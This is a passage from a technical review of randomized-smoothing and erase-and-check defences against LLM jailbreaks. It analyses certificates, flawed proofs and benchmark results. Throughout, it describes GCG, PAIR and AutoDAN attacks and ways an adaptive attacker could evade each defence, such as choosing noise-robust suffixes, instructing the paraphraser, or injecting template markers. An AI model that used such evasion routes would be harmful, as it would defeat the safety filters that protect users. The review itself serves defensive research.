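The definition of ε concerns a single suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many. The difference matters because voting can only correct errors that vary from copy to copy. Suppose every suffix still works 5% of the time after six or more changes. It then works on an occasional copy of the prompt but fails on most, so a vote over ten copies almost always stops the attack. Suppose instead that 5% of suffixes work despite any noise, while the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average is still 5%, but the resistant suffixes work on every copy, so SmoothLLM stops only about 95% of attacks however many copies it draws.

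The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the averaged curve can't show where. A defender could find out by testing each suffix on many noisy copies and looking at how the success rates vary across suffixes. The 0.99998 in the example is correct only for a suffix whose own residual rate is at most 5%.

The average may also include suffixes that never worked. At zero changes, the fitted curve gives a success rate of only about 30%, whereas a set of working attacks would start near 100%. If the other 70% failed before the defender added any noise, they lower the average at every point on the curve. The success rate after six changes would then be about 14% among the suffixes that did work, instead of 4.4%. With 14% in the formula, a vote over ten copies has about a 0.2% chance of failing. That still meets the 95% target, but it is a hundred times the risk in the original example.

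Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that defenders should refit the curve for each model and type of attack, and warn that the fitted values may not carry over to other combinations. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Under these conditions, ε is an ordinary statistical estimate. If future suffixes come from the same process as the tested ones, they should survive noise about as often.

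An attacker has no reason to keep to that process. GCG searches for suffixes that work on the exact prompt, without selecting for robustness to typos, so its suffixes are likely to be about as fragile as the method allows. Someone who knows about SmoothLLM could keep only the suffixes that survive perturbation. In the case where 5% of suffixes survive all noise, ε would be 1 for this attacker. The failed surrogate attack suggests that sturdy suffixes were hard to find with 2023 methods, but it doesn't put an upper bound on ε for untried methods.

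## Certifying a smoothed detector of harmful prompts

A defender can certify a jailbreak defence by measuring a vote, as RanMASK and CERT-ED do for classifiers, without knowing in advance how fragile an attack is. Chen and colleagues considered smoothing the model's answer, its first word, or the verdict of a separate detector that reads the prompt, and chose the detector.

### What to certify

The most direct option is to certify the model's answer. A judge marks the answer to each noisy copy of the prompt as safe or unsafe, as in SmoothLLM, and the certificate guarantees a minimum share of safe answers. For text, this minimum is too low to be of much use. At a masking rate of 10%, changing one token can reduce it to 10% or less.

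The first word matters because many jailbreak programs, including GCG, search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure". Chen and colleagues would certify that the smoothed model gives this word a probability below 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Some token must have a probability of at least 1/|V|, so "Sure" could not be the most likely one. With 50,000 tokens, the other first words would need a combined probability of more than 99.998%, which is even harder to guarantee than a safe answer. An attacker could also aim for a different opening.

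A detector labels each noisy copy of the prompt harmful or safe. The smoothed harm score is the fraction of copies labelled harmful, and the defender flags the prompt when this score reaches a threshold τ. The defender can set τ far below one half, so that an attacker has to remove nearly all the "harmful" votes instead of half of them. The guarantee only has to cover changes that lower the score, since an attacker gains little by making a harmless prompt look harmful. A low threshold increases the risk of false alarms on ordinary prompts.

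### The proof as a knapsack problem

Let p be the harm score of the original prompt x, and p′ the score of the altered prompt x′. The defender has measured p but doesn't know which copies a new attack will exploit. The proof is therefore based on the classifier with the lowest p′ among all base classifiers that would give the same p.

This is a knapsack problem like the one in AdaptDel. Each possible noisy copy z is an item with weight P(z | x) and cost P(z | x′), and the classifier packs the copies it labels harmful. The total weight has to equal p, and the total cost is p′. To make the cost as low as possible, sort the copies by the ratio

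P(z | x′) / P(z | x)

and pack them from the lowest ratio upwards until their weight reaches p. The last copy can count in part. Any other packing would include some weight at a higher ratio while leaving out some at a lower one, and exchanging the two would reduce the cost.

In the four-adjective toy case, the attacker changed "a great film" to "a good film". The ratio is 0.5 for the copy with "great", 1 for those with "fine" and "superb", and 2 for the one with "good". If the vote share on the original is 0.8, the worst classifier packs "great", "fine" and "superb", each of which adds 0.2 to p′. The total is 0.6, the same as the lost-overlap bound. If the vote is unanimous, the classifier has to pack "good" as well, so p′ is 1, whereas the lost-overlap bound guarantees only 0.8.

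The worst classifier is consistent with everything the defender has measured, so no proof based on p alone can give a stronger guarantee. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring votes at several reference prompts, which would rule out many of these hypothetical classifiers. Sorting might then no longer solve the problem.

Lee and colleagues had already used the underlying method for images, ordering noisy copies by likelihood ratio. Chen and colleagues add formulas that make the calculation practical for two kinds of token noise by grouping all copies with the same ratio.

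### Masking and random replacement

With masking, the noise hides each token independently with probability r. If the attacker changes d tokens, the copies that hide all of them have a ratio of 1 and a total probability of r^d. All other copies of the original have a ratio of 0, because the altered prompt can't produce them. The worst classifier packs the copies with a ratio of 0 first, at no cost, until it has used up their total weight of 1 − r^d. This leaves

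p′ ≥ p − (1 − r^d).

This is the same as the lost-overlap bound.

At r = 0.1, the noise hides a single changed token in 10% of copies, so the bound is above zero only if p exceeds 0.9. The threshold rises to 0.99 for two changed tokens and 0.999 for three. These thresholds are so strict because the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the copies the detector labels safe are ones that the original and altered prompts share. With two changed tokens, the prompts share only the 1% of copies in which both tokens are hidden. If the detector labels those copies safe, the altered prompt might get no "harmful" votes.

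Uniform noise instead replaces each token, with probability r, by a different token chosen at random from the vocabulary. Either prompt can then produce any copy, as in the toy case, so a truly unanimous vote would give an unlimited radius. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same vote share and noise rate, the radius is at least as large as with masking if r is at most 1 − 1/|V|. A defender could turn masked copies into uniformly noised ones by filling each mask with a random token and occasionally replacing a visible token. Both steps use only the masked copy, so they can count as part of the base classifier, and the masking bound still applies.

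The advantage almost disappears with a real vocabulary. With 50,257 tokens and r = 0.1, the noise puts any particular wrong token at a given position in about two of every million copies. A unanimous vote therefore helps against one changed token only if the defender can show that the detector labels fewer than two copies in a million safe. Even a million unanimous samples show only, at 99% confidence, that it labels fewer than about 4.6 in a million safe.

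Chen and colleagues calculated the two radii for a range of vote shares and found that the radii differed in only one case. At r = 0.25 and p = 0.93754, uniform noise certified two tokens, while masking certified only one because it fell 0.000006 short of the requirement for the second. In an actual test, p may also differ between the two methods because the detector may handle one kind of noise better.

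### What the detectors certified

Chen and colleagues built their detectors by instructing existing language models to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". Before the detector reads a noisy copy, another model tries to repair it. The proof treats repair and detection together as one base classifier.

The test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, with a million noisy copies of each. The formula used a 99% lower confidence bound on p for each request. The table gives the average certified radius at a noise rate of 10% and a threshold of 0.000046, when the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the prompt.

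| Noise | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Uniform token replacement | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Uniform character replacement | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

The first two rows are in tokens and the last is in characters. The last row gives a certificate for random character replacement that doesn't assume a suffix is k-unstable. Robey and colleagues had no such certificate for SmoothLLM. It covers fewer than four changed characters on average, whereas a GCG suffix has about 95. It also applies to a detector, not to the answers of the model that SmoothLLM protects.

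The GPT-4o detector's average of 2.02 tokens is close to 2.12, which Chen and colleagues estimate as the limit set by the meaning of the requests. The difference between 2.00 for masking and 2.02 for uniform replacement is one token across all 50 requests, so it is not evidence that either kind of noise is better.

### Why the threshold is so low

At a threshold of 0.000046, the defender flags a prompt if the detector would label about one noisy copy in 22,000 harmful. The masking formula explains why the threshold has to be so low. A certificate for d changed tokens requires

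p − (1 − r^d) ≥ τ.

Since p can't exceed 1, r^d has to be at least the threshold τ. When r = 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 makes it impossible to certify even one changed token. For one changed token, a threshold of 0.1 would require p to be exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish. A threshold of 0.000046 allows at most four changed tokens, because 0.1⁴ is 0.0001 and 0.1⁵ is 0.00001.

Chen and colleagues recalculated the radii at other thresholds, using the same votes from the Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o detectors. The table also lists the largest radius the formula allows.

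| Threshold | Largest possible radius | Average, masking | Average, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 4 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most requests are certified for either one token or four, which the averages don't show. Raising the threshold from 0.000046 to 0.0001 affects almost only the four-token certificates, which drop to three. The masking average falls by 0.25, so about a quarter of the certificates must cover four tokens. Applying the same reasoning to the other rows gives roughly 60% at one token, a tenth at zero, and very few at two or three. The radius reaches its limit of four tokens when the detector recognises almost every noisy copy, but the formula allows only one token when the detector misses between 1% and 10% of copies.

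Repeating the request makes it easier to recognise, which raises the radius until it reaches the limit. When Chen and colleagues wrote each request three times in a row, the average radius with the Llama 3 detector and 10% masking rose from 1.82 tokens to 3.94. Five repetitions gave 3.88. At 25% masking, where the limit is seven, five repetitions gave 6.84.

RanMASK avoids the need for a low threshold by masking up to 95% of the words, but that much masking makes a short harmful request unrecognizable. For the Llama 3 detector with masking, the average radius fell to 0.94 tokens at a noise rate of 50% and 0.12 at 90%, even with the low threshold.

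### False alarms

Chen and colleagues calibrated the threshold on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions for testing chatbots. They drew 100,000 noisy copies of each question. If the detector labels none of them harmful, the defender can be 99% confident that the question's true harm score is below

1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.000046.

This confidence applies to each question separately. Chen and colleagues also used the same questions to choose the threshold, so the absence of false alarms on them isn't independent evidence. They don't claim that the false alarm rate is zero on other prompts.

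I expect more trouble from harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. If the detector labels one in 10,000 noisy copies of such a question harmful, the defender has to flag the question. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by instructing the detector to answer "safe" whenever the harm is unclear. They decided against Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier, because it raised more false alarms in their tests.

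The low threshold also makes the detector difficult to use. The certificate guarantees that the true harm score stays above 0.000046, but a deployed system has to estimate that score from a sample of copies. If the score is at the threshold, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 5% chance of including at least one copy that the detector labels harmful. The defender would need about 100,000 copies to raise that chance to 99%.

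### The padded suffix region

Chen and colleagues report larger radii on a separate test meant to represent suffix attacks. They add 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of each prompt and apply noise to everything after the first ten tokens. At a noise rate of 25%, the Llama 3 detector's average radius is 6.41 tokens with uniform replacement and 6.57 with masking.

The radius counts replaced tokens in the region that receives noise, which consists of the padding and any of the request left after the first ten tokens. The certificate excludes

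- any change to the first ten tokens,
- any insertion or deletion that changes the length of the text, and
- any attack that replaces more tokens than the radius for that prompt.

An average of 6.41 therefore doesn't mean that it is safe to let an attacker append six tokens. If the defender adds the same padding to every prompt, a six-token suffix makes the text six tokens longer and the certificate no longer applies. The defender could remove six tokens of padding to keep the length fixed, and the suffix would then count as six replacements. Even so, the 20-token suffixes in Chen and colleagues' attack tests would be far outside the certified radius.

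Much of the improvement over the whole-prompt results comes from the choice of region. Many AdvBench requests are short. "Write a convincing anonymous death threat", for example, probably fits within the ten protected tokens. The noise then affects only the padding, so every copy the detector receives contains the full request. This is why the averages are close to seven tokens, the most the threshold allows at this noise rate.

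At a noise rate of 100%, the noise hides or replaces every token after the first ten. Changing those tokens can't affect the vote, so the average radius is infinite. But the detector would also miss any harmful request that starts after the tenth token.

### Erase-and-check

Deleting tokens in a fixed order can give a detector a much stronger guarantee against appended text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, call this method erase-and-check. The defender runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d deletions, and flags the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

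If the attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves the original request. The defender therefore flags the attacked prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the original. This guarantee holds for any tokens the attacker chooses, and with a deterministic filter there is no sampling error.

Certified accuracy on harmful requests is then at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them. Llama 2, used as the filter, was 92% accurate on the 520 AdvBench requests. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, was 100% accurate on 120 requests held back from training. With only 120 requests, the true rate could still be as low as about 96% at 99% confidence, and these requests came from the same dataset as the training examples.

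Smoothing with a majority vote can't match this for long suffixes, because the noise would have to mask more than 96% of the text to certify 20 replaced tokens. Chen and colleagues note that erase-and-check resembles smoothing by deletion with an extremely low threshold, since a single harmful copy is enough to flag the prompt. They don't compare its certified lengths with their own suffix radii because the two methods certify against different changes to the text.

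Kumar and colleagues extend the method to attackers who insert text elsewhere. If the attacker inserts one continuous block, the defender deletes each possible run of up to d tokens in turn and checks what remains. The number of checks is roughly d times the number of tokens in the prompt. With DistilBERT and blocks of up to 30 tokens, this took 0.30 seconds per prompt. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the defender has to try deleting every subset of up to d tokens. A 20-token prompt with up to six deletions has 60,460 versions to check, and at that setting the procedure took 28 seconds per prompt.

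Each additional check adds a chance of a false alarm. For example, deleting the last word of the harmless question "How do I build a bomb shelter?" turns it into a question about building a bomb. In the suffix version, with up to 30 deletions, the defender accepted over 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and over 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these safe prompts, and real questions may include more awkward cases. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the defender also had to delete blocks from the middle of the prompt. DistilBERT lost less accuracy, probably because Kumar and colleagues had trained it to label shortened versions of safe prompts as safe.

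Erase-and-check's guarantee also requires the original request to appear word for word in the prompt. If the attacker replaces or misspells a word in the request, deletions cannot restore it, and the guarantee no longer holds. Chen and colleagues' certificate covers a few such replacements but no insertions, so each certificate covers attacks that the other does not.

Two faster versions lack the guarantee. RandEC checks a random selection of the shortened texts, and GreedyEC repeatedly deletes the token whose removal most raises the filter's harm score. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter, and 20 appended tokens were enough to get every harmful prompt past the filter when it was used alone. RandEC caught over 90% of these attacks by checking 30% of the shortened texts. GreedyEC caught over 94% after nine deletions, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of safe prompts.

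RandEC's result depends on the suffixes failing when they are partly erased. For a 20-token suffix, only the text with exactly 20 deletions is the original request, and a random 30% sample of the texts includes it only 30% of the time. Most detections must therefore come from texts that still contain part of the suffix. Kumar and colleagues optimised the suffixes against the filter alone, so an attacker who optimised them to work even when shortened could probably reduce RandEC's detection rate considerably. Full erase-and-check doesn't have this weakness, because it always checks the original request.

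### Noise on embeddings and images

All these certificates measure changes by the number of tokens, so replacing a word with a close synonym counts as much as replacing it with gibberish. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) combines a random selection of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings, the vectors that a model uses to represent tokens. Its certificate accounts for both the number of modified tokens and how far their embeddings have moved. The method also uses dummy tokens to reserve space for a suffix, so appending text up to a fixed length counts as replacing tokens.

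The finer measure should help most when the attacker's tokens are close to the ones they replace. But an attacker who writes a suffix has no reason to stay close to the dummy tokens, so a guarantee against every suffix has to cover even the most distant vectors in the vocabulary. *Text-CRS* had this problem with inserted words, because its certified distance was too short to cover every possible word. The defender also needs access to the model's embeddings, which a provider that accepts only text doesn't offer.

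Gaussian noise suits images better. Some safety filters have to judge a picture and its caption together because each is harmless alone. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies such a filter against an attacker who changes both. Two changes that are each too small to alter the verdict could alter it together, so separate certificates for the text and the image wouldn't be enough. Delattre and colleagues therefore sort the noisy copies by a joint likelihood ratio. The Gaussian part makes this ratio vary continuously, so a single cutoff solves the knapsack problem without splitting any copy. For a stated number of changed tokens, the certificate gives the largest image change the filter can withstand. Delattre and colleagues also set the filter's threshold far below one half.

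Certifying the model's answer is more realistic when the attacker can change only the image. With Gaussian noise, a vote share of 0.6 is enough for a certificate at a threshold of one half, whereas masking 10% of tokens can't certify even a single change at that threshold. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, by Seferis, Wu and colleagues, uses a judge to sort a model's answers into categories such as harmful and harmless, then applies smoothing to the resulting labels.

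## Smoothing with paraphrases and denoising models

Masking, deletion and random characters make a text harder to read, which lowers the base classifier's accuracy. Typos also do little against jailbreaks in fluent English, because a persuasive story with a few misspelled words is still persuasive. Noise that rewrites a prompt but keeps its meaning might avoid both problems. The model should perform about as well on a paraphrase as on the original, and an attack that depends on exact wording might stop working.

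SemanticSmooth rewrites prompts and RESTA perturbs their embeddings, and both have only empirical results. Other systems mask the text, then have a language model repair each copy before classification. Of the two approaches, only repair after masking preserves a certificate. SelfDenoise works this way, so RanMASK's proof applies to it. CluCERT and Certified Semantic Smoothing claim certificates that do not hold as published.

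### SemanticSmooth

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. It rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: correcting spelling, putting verbs into the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting as markdown. The protected model does the rewriting, and its random sampling makes the copies differ. SemanticSmooth then takes a vote over the answers, as SmoothLLM does, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

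A small network chooses the kind of rewrite for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it to pick rewrites that get the model to refuse GCG and PAIR jailbreaks but still answer ordinary instructions correctly. It learned to summarise or reformat most attacks and to make only light changes to ordinary prompts.

The 2025 version tests the defence on 150 harmful requests, using jailbreaks prepared against the undefended model. PromptRS refines jailbreaks by random search. The last three columns cover ordinary tasks: following stated constraints, AlpacaEval (how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to a reference answer) and PiQA (questions about physical common sense). All figures are percentages for Vicuna 13B.

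| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PromptRS | Constraints | AlpacaEval | PiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 68.4 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 2.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 18.7 | 58.7 | 25.6 |
| Spelling correction only | 16.7 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 42.9 | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| Summaries only | 5.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 | 29.1 | 63.1 | 58.4 |
| Random choice of rewrite | 8.7 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 30.7 | 68.2 | 56.9 |
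| Learned choice of rewrite | 4.0 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 44.2 | 84.4 | 67.4 |

With the learned choice, SemanticSmooth stops fluent attacks far more often than SmoothLLM does, and it only slightly lowers performance on ordinary tasks. On GPT-3.5, it cut PAIR's success rate from 76.0% to 6.7%, while SmoothLLM cut it to 33.7%. Ordinary performance dropped more on Llama 2, where the constraints score fell from 44.7% to 31.1%, though SmoothLLM lowered it to 14.3%.

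Preserving the prompt's meaning explains only part of the gain. Choosing rewrites at random does little better than SmoothLLM against PAIR, so much of the gain comes from the network, which works partly as an attack detector. The network was trained on attacks from GCG and PAIR, which may inflate its results against those two. But in the 2024 tests it also helped against AutoDAN, which was not in its training set and refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna fell from 100% to 26%, compared with 56% under SmoothLLM.

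Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR and PromptRS directly against the defended Vicuna. PAIR succeeded on 36.0% of requests and PromptRS on 22.7%, compared with 48.7% and 37.3% against SmoothLLM. The PromptRS figures are probably too low, because against both defences it succeeded less often when run directly on the defended model than when it used prompts prepared in advance, and a real attacker could try both. Neither attack was designed to manipulate the network that chooses the rewrite. That network might only correct the spelling of a jailbreak that resembled an ordinary request, and spelling correction alone lets more than half of PAIR's attacks through.

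### Why learned rewriters resist certification

A certificate for SemanticSmooth would need an upper limit on δ, the lost overlap between the rewrites of a prompt x and those of every prompt x′ the attacker may send. P(z | x) is now the probability that a language model asked to rewrite x produces the text z.

For a single known pair, a defender with an open model could estimate δ. The defender would sample rewrites z of x, compute the probability of each one given x and given x′, and average

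max{ 0, 1 − P(z | x′) / P(z | x) }.

With enough samples, this average approaches δ, but the proof requires the largest δ over all permitted x′. If the attacker may change two words of a 20-word prompt, and each can become any of 50,000 words, there are about 475 billion altered prompts, each needing its own estimate. RanMASK and SAFER each have a formula for the largest δ, but a neural rewriter has none. The defender also can't compute these probabilities if the provider returns only text.

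Unlimited computing power wouldn't help much, because the largest δ would usually be close to 1. A rewriter that preserves meaning has to produce different texts for "How do I build a boat?" and "How do I build a bomb?", although only one word differs. The rewrites of two prompts overlap heavily only if the prompts mean nearly the same thing, and no one has a formal definition of "nearly the same meaning" that a theorem could use.

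Many jailbreaks add meaning to a request, such as a fictional setting, and a faithful rewrite keeps it. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a PAIR prompt describes a character who has to commit mail fraud in a world where crime is legal. A summary of the prompt drops that setting but keeps the character, the fraud and the instruction to begin the answer with "Sure".

Gibberish suffixes can also influence the rewriter's output. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, and only 17 of the paraphrases dropped the suffix. In the other 83, Vicuna turned the suffix into a readable instruction, such as to use a cheerful tone, write a poem or format the answer as a software test. An attacker could also address the rewriter directly, for example by telling it to copy the text unchanged.

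The table shows this conflict. Spelling correction preserves nearly all of the prompt, including most of a fluent attack. Summaries remove more of the attack but also lose details that ordinary users need, and the AlpacaEval score falls from 86.9% to 63.1%.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) introduces RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings of the user's tokens and is meant to preserve meaning without a rewriter. The model chooses each of the first 20 tokens of its answer by a vote across ten noisy copies of the prompt. It writes the rest from the prompt without noise, since an answer that begins with a refusal usually remains one. On Vicuna 13B, one setting cut GCG's success rate from 94% to 2% and PAIR's from 84.1% to 30.4%, compared with 7% and 65.8% for SmoothLLM. The AlpacaEval score fell from 61.5% to 50.3%, compared with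 27.8% for SmoothLLM. The attack prompts came from a public collection, so none were designed to defeat RESTA.

### Repair after masking

Models without special training handle RanMASK's masked text badly, a problem that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues address in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023). Training a large model on masked text is expensive, and impossible for a customer who can only send it prompts. Their system, SelfDenoise, instead prompts the model to fill in the masked words, guided by a few examples, and then to classify the completed text. At high masking rates, SelfDenoise deletes the masks and classifies the remaining words, because guesses based on so few words could change the meaning, as Ji, Hou and colleagues explain in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024).

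The masking certificate survives the repair for three reasons:

1. If the mask hides every altered word, the original and the altered text give exactly the same masked copy.
2. The repair model reads only the masked copy, so it treats that copy the same way whichever text it came from. The classifier then gives it the same label.
3. The votes can therefore differ only on copies that show at least one altered word. The share of such copies is Δ, the same as in RanMASK without repair.

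The repair model and the classifier together count as the base classifier, as in Chen and colleagues' detectors. If the repair model samples its fillings at random, the second step still works, because a given masked copy always produces the same probability distribution over labels. The repair model must not have access to the original words behind the masks.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Alpaca, an early open language model, on SST-2 and AG News. They report that when the attacker could change 5% of the words (about one word in a typical SST-2 sentence and two in a news item), certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. Repair also limited the loss of ordinary accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent, including under DeepWordBug and TextBugger, two attacks that make small edits to words.

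| Dataset | Method | No attack | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Alpaca alone | 89.0 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
| SST-2 | RanMASK | 84.0 | 52.5 | 48.0 |
| SST-2 | SelfDenoise | 90.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| AG News | Alpaca alone | 85.0 | 58.5 | 50.5 |
| AG News | RanMASK | 82.0 | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| AG News | SelfDenoise | 84.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 |

RanMASK was at a disadvantage here because its designers train the base classifier on masked text, and Zhang and colleagues didn't. The comparison shows that repair helps a model without this training, but not that repair works better than the training. Zhang and colleagues also follow RanMASK's certification procedure, so their certified figures probably rely on the same unsafe estimate of β.

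### CluCERT: discarding copies before the vote

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that SelfDenoise never checks whether its repaired copies still mean the same as the original. Their system uses a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps only the most important. It then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms, mostly from WordNet. Finally, it uses sentence vectors to group the copies by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group.

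The argument for the last step is that copies with the intended meaning should cluster together, while distorted ones scatter. Wang and colleagues' second theorem states that if filtering raises the winning label's share and lowers the others, the certified radius grows. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the classifier and 1,000 copies per text, they report these average radii, in words:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
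|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering itself adds only about a tenth of a word, and it invalidates the proof. Suppose 510 of 1,000 copies form a group labelled positive and the other 490 form a group labelled negative. CluCERT keeps the larger group, where the vote is unanimous, so the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is about 0.99. Even with the cautious choice of γ = 1 (γ plays the role of RanMASK's β), the test then accepts any attack with a lost overlap below 0.49. But an attack that moves 11 copies from the first group to the second makes the second group larger, and the filtered vote becomes unanimously negative.

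Filtering replaces the vote share of 51% with the share within the largest group. The Clopper-Pearson bound may be roughly right for this new share if the same group is largest in nearly every batch. Strictly, the bound requires independent draws, and here the decision to keep one copy depends on all the others. Combining the filtered share with Δ is a larger error, because Δ limits changes in the share of all copies. The second theorem also uses the filtered share in place of the share of all copies, so in this example it would give a larger radius for a result that 1.1% of the copies can overturn.

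A defender can filter safely by judging each copy on its own, without reference to the original text, and still counting the discarded copies in the total. Suppose 800 copies are positive and 200 negative, and the filter discards 50 positive and 150 negative ones. Out of all 1,000 copies, the positive lead rises from 60 percentage points to 70, and the usual test still applies. CluCERT divides by the 800 remaining copies instead, which inflates the lead to 87.5 points.

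The synonyms cause a more serious problem. The proof of the first theorem assumes that two texts give the same copy whenever the altered words are hidden. This holds for SelfDenoise, but CluCERT replaces the hidden words with their synonyms. In an example from the conference version, "flights" becomes "travel" in one copy and "departures" in another. If the attacker changes "thoughtful" to "careless", every copy of the altered text contains "careless" or one of its synonyms at that position. Unless the two words share a substitute, no copy can come from both texts, and the lost overlap is 1 instead of Δ. CluCERT in effect combines SAFER's noise with RanMASK's formula. A valid certificate would have to compare the synonym lists, as SAFER does, and would cover only listed words.

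CluCERT also computes the radius on the shortened text. Changing one word of the full text could change which words the language model keeps, so the shortened texts might differ in many positions. The definition of γ takes the worst case over all texts, changes and masks, so for a deterministic classifier γ equals 1 if any permitted change can alter any label. Wang and colleagues set γ to the vote share, as Zeng and colleagues do with β.

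The published radii are therefore not certificates, but the attack tests don't depend on the theorems. With Vicuna as the classifier, TextBugger succeeded against CluCERT on 29.8% of AG News texts, compared with 34.4% for SelfDenoise and 47.1% for RanMASK. On SST-2, the rates were 41.3%, 44.6% and 52.3%.

### Certified Semantic Smoothing: a protected part of the prompt

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the user's text from the system prompt and the fixed template around it. Every copy keeps the whole template but only k of the N user tokens, chosen at random. The model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, ignores the other user tokens, so the visible tokens keep their original positions. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from incomplete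 text.

They report that, with 70% of the user's tokens visible, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on ordinary tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. With SmoothLLM, the success rate was 3.5% and accuracy was 74.3%. They also report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens, far more than masking allows at such a low noise rate.

The proof begins correctly. As in RanMASK, if the attacker replaces r user tokens, a copy hides all of them with probability

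ρ = C(N−r, k) / C(N, k).

The lost overlap is 1 − ρ, so the proof arrives at the usual test for the top two labels, p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ). But the theorem and the algorithm state

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ,

and the proof asserts without justification that the two conditions are the same. The printed version asks for a lead that is smaller by exactly 1, or 100 percentage points.

With 70% of the tokens visible and one token replaced, ρ is 0.3. The proof would require an impossible lead of 1.4. The printed test requires only 0.4, so a label with 70% of a two-label vote passes. Suppose the model refuses every copy of the original prompt but complies whenever the attacker's token is visible. The refusal share falls from 100% to 30%, so the decision changes even though it was certified.

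The next table compares the largest radius each condition allows for a long prompt. Each radius is based on a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the settings Cheng and colleagues used.

| User tokens visible | Limit from the proof | Limit from the printed test | Reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 90 | 28 |
| 30% | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| 50% | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| 70% | 0 | 7 | 8 |

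The last two medians exceed even the printed test's limits, so the procedure as described can't have produced them. The discussion of the results also misreports the main table, giving SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 4.2% and a radius of 2.10 tokens. In the table, these numbers are the radius and the running time in seconds.

The low attack success rates don't depend on the theorem. They may be due as much to fine-tuning as to smoothing, since the main comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned model without smoothing.

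Even with the correct condition, the certificate would cover only replacements within the user's text that leave the boundary and the number of tokens unchanged. Protecting the template is reasonable if the application adds it separately and always knows which tokens the user typed. If the software instead finds the boundary by searching the finished prompt for template markers, a user could type one and move text into the protected part. That text would appear in every copy, so ρ would be zero after a single change.

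Cheng and colleagues also count insertions and deletions as edits in their problem statement, but their proof compares two texts of the same length. A GCG attack appends a suffix of about 20 tokens to the request, so a certificate for the original request would not cover the longer text, whatever the radius.

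## How real paraphrase and semantic attacks differ from the certified changes

The table compares what each method lets the attacker change, what the defender must know or assume, and what the defender can guarantee. Guarantees based on a measured vote also have a stated chance of being wrong because of sampling error.

| Method | Changes open to the attacker | What the defender must know or assume | Guarantee |
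|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Any number of words, each replaced with a listed synonym | The attacker uses the defender's synonym table | The label stays the same |
| RanMASK | Up to d words, each replaced with anything | A safe value of β, such as 1, and a fixed number of words | The label stays the same |
| CERT-ED, AdaptDel | Up to d insertions, deletions and substitutions | Nothing about the attack except d | The label stays the same |
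| SmoothLLM | One suffix | The suffix fails exactly when k or more of its characters change, and the defender knows k | The vote stops this attack with a known probability |
| SmoothLLM, (k, ε) version | A suffix like those already tested | After k or more changes, the suffix works with probability at most ε | The vote stops this attack with at least a known probability |
| Smoothed harm detector | Up to d replaced tokens | A fixed number of tokens | The harm score stays above the threshold |
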